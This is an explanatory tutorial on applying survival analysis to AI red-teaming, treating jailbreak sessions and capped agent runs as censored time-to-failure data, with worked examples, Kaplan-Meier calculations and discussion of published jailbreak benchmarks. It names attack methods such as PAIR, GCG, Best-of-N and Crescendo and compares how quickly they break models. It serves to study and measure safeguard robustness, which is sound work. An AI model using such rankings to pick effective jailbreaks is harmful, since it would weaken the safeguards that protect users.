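# Analysing red-team effort and AI agent runs as censored time-to-failure data

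## Tests that stop before anything fails

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient relapsing or a pump breaking down. Unlike a simple average of the times, it accounts for cases where the event has not happened yet. Safety tests of AI systems produce many such cases, because testers often run out of time, money or computing power before anything goes wrong.

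Suppose a company hires someone to red-team its chatbot before release, which means attacking it as an adversary would. The tester looks for a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. After five hours the tester has found nothing and gives up.

Suppose a different team is testing an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by itself by running commands, reading the results and choosing its next step. Each attempt at a task is called an agent run. The team limits how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each run may use. One run reaches its limit of ten million tokens before finishing the task, without having made a fatal mistake.

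Neither test ended in a failure, so each gives a lower bound on the time to failure. If a jailbreak exists, this tester would have needed more than five hours to find one. If the agent was ever going to make an unrecoverable error, the first would have come after more than ten million tokens.

Real tests have the same problem. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A tester with a four-hour contract would have reported that the biological safeguards held.

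*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much it costs to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked across every domain tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound rather than an observed cost like the $58, and FAR.AI is careful not to call it a "certificate of safety".

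With agents, the caps can be very large and still bite. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark, and they warn that a failed run may simply have run out of budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* has an example: The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, which no model completed on a budget below 30 million tokens. (The event on the clock in these evaluations is success, where a safety test would usually time an error. A capped run leaves the same gap in the data either way.)

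### Survival, hazard and censoring

The *event* is the failure under study, such as the first jailbreak or the agent's first unrecoverable error. The *clock* measures the total effort so far, in attempts, hours, tokens or money. $T$ is the clock reading when the event happens.

Attempts are the easiest clock to start with. The *hazard* at attempt $k$ is the probability that this attempt succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed:

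$$h_k = P(T = k \mid T \ge k).$$

The *survival function* $S(k) = P(T > k)$ is the probability that $k$ attempts go by without a break. For that to happen each attempt has to fail in turn, so

$$S(k) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_k),$$

and the probability that the first break comes at exactly attempt $k$ is $S(k-1)\,h_k$.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) measures time this way, counting how many responses a language model gives to the same prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. If the responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability $p$, the hazard is $p$ at every attempt and $S(k) = (1-p)^k$. The paper gives one in a million as an example of $p$ and ten responses per prompt as an example budget. With those values, about 99,999 out of 100,000 prompts would produce no unsafe response.

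The hazard can change from one attempt to the next, though, which is why $h$ has a subscript. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal may be more likely to succeed on the fiftieth try than on the first, or may be less likely to if they tried their best ideas first.

Hours are continuous, so on that clock the hazard becomes a rate. If $f(t)$ is the probability density of $T$, then

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)},$$

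which is the rate of breaks at time $t$ among sessions still unbroken at $t$. The *cumulative hazard* adds this up from the start, $H(t) = \int_0^t h(u)\,du$, and it determines survival through $S(t) = e^{-H(t)}$. For example, a hazard of 0.08 per hour kept up for five hours gives $H(5) = 0.4$ and $S(5) = 0.67$, so about a third of such sessions would break within five hours. The cumulative hazard is not a probability and can go above 1. After 25 hours at the same rate it is 2, and survival is down to 0.14.

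When time is counted in attempts, the cumulative hazard is the sum $h_1 + \dots + h_k$, and the exponential formula is only approximate, but close when each $h_k$ is small. For 100 attempts with a hazard of 1% each, the survival probability is 0.366 by the exact product and 0.368 by the exponential formula.

A session is *right-censored* if it stops at some time $c$ before the event, so we know only that $T > c$. Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, calls it Type I censoring when a study follows every unit for the same fixed time, so the study's length is known in advance but the number of events is random. A uniform token cap works this way. Human red-teamers may each stop at a different hour, so the analysis has to account for different stopping times.

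### Ten sessions and their likelihood

Here are ten invented red-team sessions, which later sections will use again. The clock is hours and the event is the first jailbreak.

| Session | Hours | How it ended | Adds to the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | jailbreak | $f(1)$ |
| 2 | 2 | stopped unbroken | $S(2)$ |
| 3 | 2 | stopped unbroken | $S(2)$ |
| 4 | 3 | jailbreak | $f(3)$ |
| 5 | 4 | jailbreak | $f(4)$ |
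| 6 | 5 | stopped unbroken | $S(5)$ |
| 7 | 5 | stopped unbroken | $S(5)$ |
| 8 | 8 | jailbreak | $f(8)$ |
| 9 | 10 | stopped unbroken | $S(10)$ |
| 10 | 10 | stopped unbroken | $S(10)$ |

The likelihood is the probability of getting these data under some assumed hazard, and fitting a model means finding the hazard that makes it largest. A session that broke at hour 3 contributes $f(3)$. A session that stopped at hour 5 contributes $S(5)$, because five hours without a break is exactly what the tester saw. Write $t_i$ for the length of session $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be 1 if it broke and 0 if it didn't. Then the likelihood of the whole set is

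$$L = \prod_i f(t_i)^{\delta_i}\, S(t_i)^{1-\delta_i} = \prod_i h(t_i)^{\delta_i}\, S(t_i).$$

The second form follows from $f = hS$ and is easier to read. Every session contributes its probability of surviving until the moment it ended, and each session that ended in a break also contributes the hazard at that moment. According to lecture slides from Duke University, this holds for any type of survival model as long as the censoring is independent, a condition discussed below.

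To get a number out, assume for the moment that the hazard is a constant $\lambda$. Then $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, and the likelihood collapses to

$$L = \lambda^4 e^{-50\lambda},$$

where 4 is the number of jailbreaks and 50 is the total hours of testing, 16 of them in the broken sessions and 34 in the unbroken ones. Setting the derivative of $\log L$ to zero gives $\lambda = 4/50 = 0.08$ per hour, or an average of 12.5 hours to a jailbreak. Four breaks are not much to go on. The standard error is about 0.04, half the estimate itself, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that the hazard is flat. (The Kaplan-Meier curve, an estimate of $S(t)$ that assumes no shape, does without that assumption.) Still, 12.5 hours is a useful reference point for seeing what the obvious shortcuts do.

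Dropping the six unbroken sessions and averaging the rest underestimates the average time to a break. The breaks at 1, 3, 4 and 8 hours average 4 hours, less than a third of 12.5 hours. A session counts towards this average only if it broke before its tester stopped, which favours quick breaks. Dropping the six also discards 34 of the 50 hours of testing, including the two ten-hour sessions, which are the best evidence in the set that the safeguards work.

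The other shortcut is to score the six unbroken sessions as "secure" and report an attack success rate of 4 in 10. This assumes that more time would not have produced a jailbreak. Two of those sessions stopped at two hours, and three of the four jailbreaks came later than that. If every tester had stopped at two hours, the success rate would have been 1 in 10 with the same safeguards. Under the fitted hazard of 0.08, a session still unbroken at two hours has a 47% chance of breaking in the next eight. Scoring it as secure ignores that chance and gives it the same weight as a ten-hour session.

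### Where the methods come from

The statistics grew out of actuarial work, where insurers wanted to estimate how long people live from records of deaths and the ages of people still alive. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients withdraw or a trial ends while they are still well, and reliability engineers have it when components are still running at the end of a bench test.

Computer scientists encountered censoring when they tried to predict how long a solver would take on a hard problem. *SATzilla* (2011) describes a system that chooses among solvers for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. One run can take weeks while another, on a problem of the same size, takes milliseconds, so researchers stop runs at a fixed cutoff. *Run2Survive* (2020) reports that more than 70% of the data points are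 censored in some cases within a standard benchmark collection.

According to *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), most earlier work on solvers treated a capped run as if it had finished at the cap. Doing that to the ten sessions gives an average of 5 hours. According to *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021), both this practice and ignoring capped runs systematically underestimate the true run time. PAR10, a common scoring rule in the field, instead counts a timed-out run as ten times the cutoff. With each session's own stopping time as the cutoff, it would give an average of 35.6 hours, which depends more on the choice of ten than on anything the testers did.

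*SATzilla* used a better method, which the statisticians Schmee and Hahn published in 1979. The method first fits a model as though the capped runs had finished at the cap. It then uses that model to estimate how long each capped run would have taken, given that it had already reached the cap, refits the model with those estimates, and repeats these two steps until the estimates converge.

The same steps can be done by hand on the ten sessions if the hazard is constant, because the expected time remaining in an unbroken session then doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The first fit gives an average of 5 hours. Adding 5 hours to each of the six unbroken sessions raises the average to 8 hours, and adding 8 hours instead raises it to 9.8. With further repeats, the average converges to 12.5 hours, the same answer obtained directly from the likelihood.

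The closest parallel to red-teaming is probably fuzzing, in which a program (the fuzzer) feeds other software many generated inputs to try to trigger bugs. *Magma* (2020) introduced a benchmark for comparing fuzzers, built from seven widely used pieces of software with 118 known bugs put back in. The paper reports campaigns of 24 hours and of seven days, each repeated ten times. Fuzzers often failed to find a given bug in the time allowed, so the paper uses Kaplan-Meier curves to estimate the probability that the bug would remain undiscovered.

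The ranking of the fuzzers changed with the length of the campaign. Honggfuzz was faster to trigger bugs within 24 hours, but over seven days MOPT-AFL overtook it by triggering 11 additional bugs after the first day, none of which honggfuzz triggered. Anyone planning a week-long campaign would have chosen the wrong fuzzer from the one-day results. *The Impact of Magma* (2026) counts at least 45 papers that have used the benchmark since 2021.

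### What the likelihood assumes about stopping

Using $S(c)$ for an unbroken session is correct only if the fact that it stopped at $c$ gives no information about when it would have failed. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical tutorial, the assumption is that patients whose follow-up ends early have the same survival prospects as those who remain under observation. For the ten sessions, the assumption is that the two that stopped at two hours had the same hazard from then on as the seven that continued.

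Davidov and colleagues write this as $C \perp T \mid X$, meaning that the stopping point $C$ is independent of the event time $T$ given what the analyst knows about the prompt, $X$. They can guarantee this because they set the number of attempts for each prompt before sampling begins. That number may depend on the prompt, but they do not adjust it based on the responses. A token cap fixed in advance gives the same guarantee, at least if nothing else can end the run.

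A human tester who stops after five hours, by contrast, has seen five hours of responses and may well be stopping because of them. If testers tend to quit when a target looks hopeless, the sessions that ended without a failure are harder cases than the rest, and the rate of 0.08 per hour is too high. Statisticians call this informative censoring, and we cannot tell from the times in the table whether it happened.

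## Choosing the failure, the unit and the clock

Building the table of ten sessions required three decisions: what to count as a jailbreak, what each row should represent (here, one tester's session), and how to measure time (here, in hours). Other choices would have produced different event times and different censored rows from the same logs.

### What counts as a break

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, which AISI defines as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. For biological misuse requests, finding one took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. AISI also found that some models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak. If the failure event were a single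 harmful answer, such a model could fail on the first attempt, however long a universal jailbreak took to find.

Partial compliance raises the same problem within a single conversation. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three language-model judges score every reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (a complete, usable answer). A conversation counted as broken once at least two judges gave a 4 or higher. The attacker, also a language model, had up to ten rounds per conversation, and 4 of the 15 conversations broke. Three of them got a 5 from every judge in the first round. The fourth got a 4, a 5 and a 4 in the second round.

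Suppose we now want a stricter event, a 5 from at least two judges. The fourth conversation no longer contains one, and because the test stopped at round two, it is right-censored there rather than counted as surviving all ten rounds. Loosening the definition is easier. If a 3 were enough (general information that nobody could act on directly), we could search the logs for the first score of 3 or higher, and every event time would stay the same or move earlier. So it makes sense to record the score of every reply and to stop only on the strictest threshold anyone is likely to want.

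The paper's average break round of 1.25 covers only the four broken conversations. The other eleven all lasted ten rounds. The hazard was 20% in the first round (3 of 15 conversations broke) and 8% in the second (1 of the remaining 12). None of the remaining eleven broke in their 88 combined rounds after that. The hazard may therefore fall quickly, but this is weak evidence because there was only one conversation for each pairing of request and model.

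### What each row stands for

A row could be one harmful request, one attacker's session, or a whole campaign against a model. AISI's seven-hour figure is for a campaign, so the comparison between its two systems is based on two observations. In automated benchmarks, each request is usually a row, so there are hundreds of observations.

The choice of unit affects how safe a model looks. Suppose a red-team campaign tries 50 harmful requests up to 20 times each, and the model has a 95% chance of resisting all 20 attempts at any given request. With the request as the unit, the model is 95% robust. If the outcomes are independent across requests, the chance that the model resists all 50 is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, so a campaign that counts any harmful answer as the event will probably succeed. The campaign also has a longer clock, since it can run for up to 1,000 attempts, compared with 20 for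 each request.

Outcomes on different requests are probably not independent, because an attack that works on one request often works on others. The choice of unit also determines what an error bar means. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared eleven automated attacks and computed confidence intervals by resampling the harmful requests 2,000 times while keeping the model's existing replies. These intervals show how much the results depend on which requests were in the benchmark but, as the paper points out, not how much they would vary if someone ran the attacks again. We would need data from several attackers to make claims about attackers in general.

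### What the clock counts

He and colleagues count target calls, meaning queries to the model under attack. Every attack without access to the model's internals has to make them, anyone can count them, and a provider may limit or suspend an account that makes too many. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that a query count treats a template that needs little computation the same as an optimisation step that needs a lot. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, and argue that FLOPs can be converted into energy, hours or money by applying a conversion factor. The first group replies that outsiders can only estimate the FLOPs used inside a closed model.

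Expert hours are different again. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The article also describes an attack on an unnamed AI system in which an algorithm sent thousands of automated prompts. A clock that counts expert hours would barely register those prompts. (For agents, evaluators sometimes use the time a task takes a human, which is a scale of difficulty more than of effort.)

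Even turns and target calls can differ. In *ADVERSA*, the attacker model refused to write a prompt in three rounds, so the 15 conversations had 115 rounds but only 112 target calls. All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model appears slightly more resistant when time is counted in rounds rather than calls.

The choice of clock can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Attacks A and B each try the same five harmful requests. A uses a slow model to write each query and sends 5 an hour. B makes quick random changes and sends 60 an hour. Both run until the target model has complied with every request.

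| Request | A: queries | A: hours | B: queries | B: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.2 | 54 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.0 | 24 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 30 | 6.0 | 90 | 1.5 |

With a cap of 20 queries per request, A breaks four requests and B breaks one. With a cap of one hour, A breaks two and B breaks four. The choice of cap also changes which requests are censored. For A, request 5 is censored under the query cap, and requests 3, 4 and 5 are censored under the hour cap. For B, requests 1, 3, 4 and 5 are censored under the query cap, and only request 5 is censored under the hour cap.

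We can fit a constant hazard to each version by dividing breaks by total exposure, as before. Under the query cap, A has 4 breaks in 42 queries (0.095 per query) and B has 1 in 92 (0.011). Under the hour cap, A has 2 breaks in 4.2 hours (0.48 per hour) and B has 4 in 3.1 hours (1.29). A is almost nine times as fast per query, and B is nearly three times as fast per hour. Both results are correct, so the better choice depends on the attacker's limits. An attacker who expects a ban after 20 queries would do better with A, and one who has a free afternoon and isn't worried about bans would do better with B.

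Logs capped on one clock may be useless on another. The 20-query cap allows A up to four hours on a request but B only 20 minutes, so nobody could work out B's one-hour result from those logs. In this example, every query from the same attack takes the same time. If queries on hard requests took longer, a fixed query cap would stop hard and easy requests after different lengths of time, and censoring that was non-informative on the query clock could become informative on the hour clock.

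Real attacks do swap places like this. He and colleagues also counted attacker calls, which go to the language model that writes the attack prompts. They asked how much effort it took to break 60% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ReNeLLM, an attack that can rewrite a prompt several times before sending it, needed a budget of 1 target call and used 17.5 attacker calls per request on average. PAIR, which sends each rewrite to the target and adjusts to the reply, needed a budget of 13 target calls but used only 7.1 attacker calls. (PAIR makes one attacker call per target call. Its average is lower than 13 because requests that broke early stopped using up calls.)

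### How budgets change rankings

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested five attacks that work through a conversation of several turns. They used 159 harmful requests and four target models. In the full-budget setting each attack ran as its inventors had configured it, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the limited setting every attack had at most 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing. They also rescored the results, counting a success only when three different judges all agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5, in percent:

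| Attack | Full budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Full budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

CoA leads in the first column, FITD in the second and XTeaming in the last two. Crescendo goes from last place to second once both the budget and the judge are the same for everyone. The budget matters a lot, but for CoA and FITD the judge matters more. Tightening the budget lowered CoA's score by 35 points, and tightening the judging lowered it by 60.

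The limited setting caps attacks at ten exchanges and also changes the retry rules. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate rose from 74.2% in the full setting to 79.3% in the limited one. Cutting a log short can only remove breaks, so the rise must come from the new retry rules or from chance differences between runs. The comparison between attacks is still fair, but the two settings don't give two points on one survival curve.

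*Fair ASR* does give such curves, because it records the call on which each request first broke, up to 100 target calls. On the 100 requests of one benchmark, averaged over five target models, PAIR ranked last of eight attacks at 1 call (0.8% broken), third at 5 calls (29.8%) and sixth at 100 (54.4%). At 5 calls, TAP, which explores a branching tree of prompts, led Best-of-N, which sends many random variations of the same request, by 36.4% to 27.2%. They tied at 30 calls, and Best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% at 100. ReNeLLM, however, came first at every budget the paper ranks, from 40.4% at 1 call to 99.4% at 100.

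The paper also gives an average number of target calls, counting each unbroken request as 100, the cap. Statisticians call this a restricted mean. It is fine for comparing attacks under the same cap but, as with the capped solver runs, it underestimates the average effort needed to break a request. In one test, Rainbow Teaming broke none of 200 requests on gpt-oss-120b, so its average was 100.

Some attacks can make only a limited number of distinct attempts. CodeAttack has eight fixed templates, and He and colleagues ran each once with randomness turned off. More calls would not change the result for a request that survives all eight if the event is "CodeAttack breaks it", but the request is right-censored at eight calls if the event is "some attack breaks it".

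Ehghaghi and colleagues used compute as the clock when they ran three attacks on ten models for up to ten queries. Against Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR broke 97% of requests within ten queries and JailBroken, which picks from fixed templates, broke 94%. But by the point where half the requests had broken, PAIR had used an average of 38.9 trillion FLOPs per request and JailBroken 22.8 trillion. Some of this reversal may come from comparing success after ten queries with compute at the halfway point, but PAIR also uses compute to run a second language model at every step.

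Measuring effort in compute also makes larger targets look harder to break, because each step on a larger model takes more compute. GCG, an attack that uses the target's own gradients, needed about 20 times as much compute to break half the requests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion one. The larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters, and the compute needed to run a model grows in proportion, so most of the 20-fold increase would appear even if both models broke after the same number of steps. The larger model was also somewhat harder to break when effort was counted in queries, with 73% of requests broken within ten queries, against 99% for the smaller model.

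When an attack never broke half the requests, the paper records the median number of queries needed as infinite. PAIR had broken 42% of requests by the tenth query against one version of the Tulu 3 model, and it might have reached half within a few more. A lower bound of "more than ten queries" would describe this result better.

### A success rate with a discount for effort

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose putting the effort into the score itself. Their reason for counting calls is that each one gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. The score, ASR-STEP, gives each request

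$$Z_i = \max\left\{0,\; S_i - 0.2\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it didn't, $K_i$ is the number of calls after the first, and $N$ is the most the budget allows. The final score is the average over all requests. A success on the first call earns 1, one that uses half the budget earns 0.95, and one that uses all of it earns 0.8.

ASR-STEP gives a failed attack 0, whether the attacker tried ten times or a thousand. We can apply it to the ten sessions by using hours in place of calls and a budget of ten hours. The four breaks earn 0.998, 0.982, 0.968 and 0.872, so the score over all ten sessions is 0.382, a little under the plain success rate of 0.4. If the two testers who stopped at two hours had gone on to ten and still found nothing, we would have 16 more hours of evidence that the safeguards hold, and the estimated hazard would drop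 from 0.08 to 0.06 per hour. ASR-STEP would stay at 0.382. It doesn't account for censoring, because it counts effort only when the attack succeeds.

The discount also depends on the budget. A success after 10 extra calls counts as 0.95 if $N$ is 20 and more than 0.999 if $N$ is 250. In the paper's experiments, PAIR had a budget of 20 iterations and GCG had 250, so the same number of calls discounts PAIR's successes much more than GCG's.

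The reported results contain less information about timing than the formula implies. Every PAIR score is exactly 0.8 times the plain success rate: 17% becomes 13.6%, 31% becomes 24.8% and 60% becomes 48%. This can only happen if every success was counted as using the full budget, and the paper reports that PAIR used all 20 iterations. For GCG, $K_i$ is the step at which the optimiser reached its lowest loss, which may not be the first step that would have broken the target. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the plain success rate alongside their score. A list of first-success times and stopping times would be more useful than either, since anyone could compute both numbers from it.

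### Judges that miss breaks or invent them

All these event times depend on someone recognising a break, and in automated tests that is usually another language model. Suppose each attempt has a true chance $h$ of breaking the target. The judge catches a real break with probability $s$ and wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability $\varphi$. The hazard in the log is then

$$h_{\text{logged}} = s\,h + (1-h)\,\varphi.$$

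If the true hazard is 0.1% per attempt, and the judge catches every real break but also flags 1% of harmless replies, the logged hazard is about 1.1%, or about eleven times the true value. Half the targets then appear to break within 63 attempts, when the true median is 693.

If the test stops at the first flag, a false alarm also keeps us from observing the real failure, so we know only that it would have come later. When a person reads the transcript and finds the flagged reply harmless, the session should be recorded as right-censored at that attempt.

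*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction. It multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. In the example, with a cap of 100 attempts, 67% of targets would seem to break and only 9% of the flags would be real, so the corrected rate would be 6%, compared with a true rate of 9.5%. The corrected rate is too low because it counts sessions that ended on a false alarm as having survived all 100 attempts. Treating those sessions as censored recovers the true hazard of 0.1%, provided false alarms are no more common on targets close to breaking.

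False alarms may be very common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts 5,205 were harmless. (The text gives 78% as the harmful share, but the counts and the distribution of scores suggest that 78% is the harmless share.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge had already flagged all these replies as harmful, so they are probably harder to classify than typical ones. False alarms affected Best-of-N most, since it can make up to 10,000 attempts per request and each is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

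Missed breaks make the recorded times too long, because the session carries on and the log shows a later break or none at all (methods for late detection are covered further on). We can't estimate from the paper how common misses are, because people labelled only the flagged replies. Requiring several judges to agree, as Zhang and colleagues did, isn't enough, because on some requests the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

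It may help to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most of the runs contained several harmful replies. Several flagged replies make it easier to be sure that the target produced a harmful reply at some point. To find out when, someone still has to read them in order and record the first truly harmful one as the failure.

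## Success rates compared with the Kaplan-Meier curve

We can estimate the survival function $S(t)$ from each session's break time or stopping time. The earlier fit to the ten sessions assumed the same hazard in every hour, but the Kaplan-Meier curve doesn't need that assumption. Kaplan and Meier published the method in 1958 in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, and it is now the usual first step with censored data.

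### Building the curve

Survival to attempt $k$ is the product of the chances of getting through each attempt, $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_k)$. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates each hazard separately and multiplies the results. Let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$ be the times at which sessions broke, $d_j$ the number that broke at $t_j$, and $r_j$ the number *at risk*, meaning still running and unbroken just before $t_j$. Of the $r_j$ sessions that could have broken at that moment, $d_j$ did, which contributes

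$$h_j^{d_j}(1-h_j)^{r_j-d_j}$$

to the likelihood. This is largest when $h_j = d_j/r_j$, the observed share. At times when no session broke, the likelihood is largest with a hazard of zero. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{r_j}\right).$$

A session that ends unbroken counts in $r_j$ only until it ends, so the number of breaks at each later time is divided by a smaller number of sessions. If one session ends unbroken at the same recorded time as another breaks, Kaplan and Meier treat the break as coming first.

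For the ten sessions, the calculation has four steps:

| Hour of break | At risk | Broke | Share surviving | $\hat S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.643 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.429 |

Only seven sessions are at risk at hour 3, because one has broken and two stopped at hour 2. By hour 8 the two five-hour sessions have gone as well. The estimated chance of a break within ten hours is $1 - 0.429$, or 57%, compared with an attack success rate of 40%. (The constant hazard gives 55%, so it was a reasonable guess for these data.)

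The encyclopedia entry *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes an equivalent procedure, due to the statistician Bradley Efron, that shows where the extra 17 points come from. Each session starts with a weight of 0.1. When a session stops unbroken, its weight is shared equally among the sessions that lasted longer. The 0.2 from the two sessions that stopped at hour 2 raises each of the remaining seven to 0.129. The 0.257 from the two that stopped at hour 5 then raises each of the last three to 0.214. The four breaks have weights of 0.1, 0.129, 0.129 and 0.214, which add up to 0.571. The break at hour 8 counts for more than two sessions because it also represents sessions that stopped too early to show whether they would have broken by then.

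The Kaplan-Meier curve works only if the sessions that stopped would have been as likely to succeed later as those that continued. Kaplan and Meier say this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny", and later sections cover what happens when it fails.

The attack success rate is too low, but dropping the sessions that stopped before hour 10 without a break gives a figure that is too high, because it removes the early stops and keeps the early breaks. That leaves four breaks and two survivors, a break rate of 67%. Kaplan and Meier give an example of the same mistake. A lab tests 100 items, of which 70 fail in their first year and 15 in their second. A year after starting the first batch, the lab starts testing another 1,000. Of these, 750 fail in their first year, and the study ends with the other 250 still working.

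The first batch alone suggests that 15% of items last two years. Dropping the 250 items in the second batch that survived the first year, after which they were no longer followed, gives 15 out of 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd. Counting those 250 as two-year survivors, as an attack success rate would, gives 24%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate multiplies first-year survival in both batches (280 of 1,100) by second-year survival in the first batch (15 of 30), the only one followed for a second year. This gives 12.7%. A team that pools a long red-team campaign with a larger but shorter one would have data like this.

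The curve also gives a median, the first time at which $\hat S(t)$ falls to one half or below. The median for the ten sessions is 8 hours, twice the 4-hour average among the sessions that broke.

Averages like that 4-hour figure appear in practice. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four language models 100 times each as automated attackers on the same vulnerable system. Claude made its first successful exploit at iteration 4.03 on average and GPT-4o-mini at 6.04. Claude's average covers only the 69 runs in which it succeeded. The other 31 ended before any exploit, mostly because of API errors, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all 100 of its runs. The paper reports this, but a reader who looks only at the averages would conclude that Claude is the more dangerous attacker.

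The Kaplan-Meier curve ends at hour 10. Two sessions were still unbroken when they stopped, so we know only that later survival lies between 0 and 0.429. A more precise estimate requires a parametric model, which the next section covers.

### Error bars and averages

The usual error estimate for the curve is Greenwood's formula:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}[\hat S(t)] = \hat S(t)^2 \sum_{t_j \le t}\frac{d_j}{r_j(r_j-d_j)}.$$

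Each step in the curve is an estimated proportion with its own sampling error, and the sum combines these errors. Steps with few sessions at risk add the most. At hour 10 the sum is $1/90 + 1/42 + 1/30 + 1/6 = 0.235$, so the standard error is $0.429 \times \sqrt{0.235} = 0.21$. The last break accounts for 71% of the sum because only three sessions were still at risk.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.84 for $S(10)$. With small samples this kind of interval can go below 0 or above 1, so statisticians often calculate it for $\log(-\log S)$ and convert back:

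$$\hat S(t)^{\exp\{\pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma(t)/[\hat S(t)\ln \hat S(t)]\}},$$

where $\hat\sigma(t)$ is the standard error. This gives 0.07 to 0.76, so the chance of a break within ten hours could be anywhere from 24% to 93%. We can get an interval for the median by finding where the two limits cross one half. The lower limit is already below one half at hour 1, and the upper limit never gets there, so the interval runs from 1 hour to infinity.

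The naive estimate of 40% is well inside the interval around the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 57%, so ten sessions are too few to show that it is wrong. But the naive estimate is biased, and more data would not remove the bias. If a thousand sessions broke and stopped in the same pattern, the estimates would still be 40% and 57%, but the interval would be narrow enough to exclude 40%.

Testers may also want an average. The full mean depends on what happens after hour 10, which is why the 12.5 hours from the constant hazard was so dependent on its assumption. The *restricted mean* avoids this by counting time only up to a limit $L$. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the mean of the smaller of $T$ and $L$, which equals the area under the survival curve:

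$$\mu(L) = E[\min(T,L)] = \int_0^L S(t)\,dt.$$

For the ten sessions up to hour 10, the area is

$$1(1) + 2(0.900) + 1(0.771) + 4(0.643) + 2(0.429) = 7.0 \text{ hours}.$$

If every tester worked until a break or for ten hours, whichever came first, the average session would last about 7 hours, with a standard error of about 1.2 hours. The constant-hazard model gives 6.9 hours with the same limit, so the two methods agree closely over the range the data cover.

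### When every target gets the same budget

Most automated benchmarks give every target the same budget and end a test early only if the attack succeeds. In that case, the attack success rate equals one minus the Kaplan-Meier survival estimate at the budget.

To see why, suppose there are $N$ targets with a common budget $B$, and $D$ of them break within it. Targets leave the risk set before $B$ only by breaking, so the number at risk at each step is the number that survived the step before: $r_1 = N$ and $r_{j+1} = r_j - d_j$. Each numerator in the product then cancels with the next denominator:

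$$\hat S(B) = \frac{N-d_1}{N}\cdot\frac{N-d_1-d_2}{N-d_1}\cdots\frac{N-D}{N-D+d_m} = \frac{N-D}{N},$$

where $d_m$ is the number of breaks at the last break time. So $1 - \hat S(B) = D/N$, which is the attack success rate. The same cancellation works at any earlier time $t$, where $1 - \hat S(t)$ is just the share of targets broken by then.

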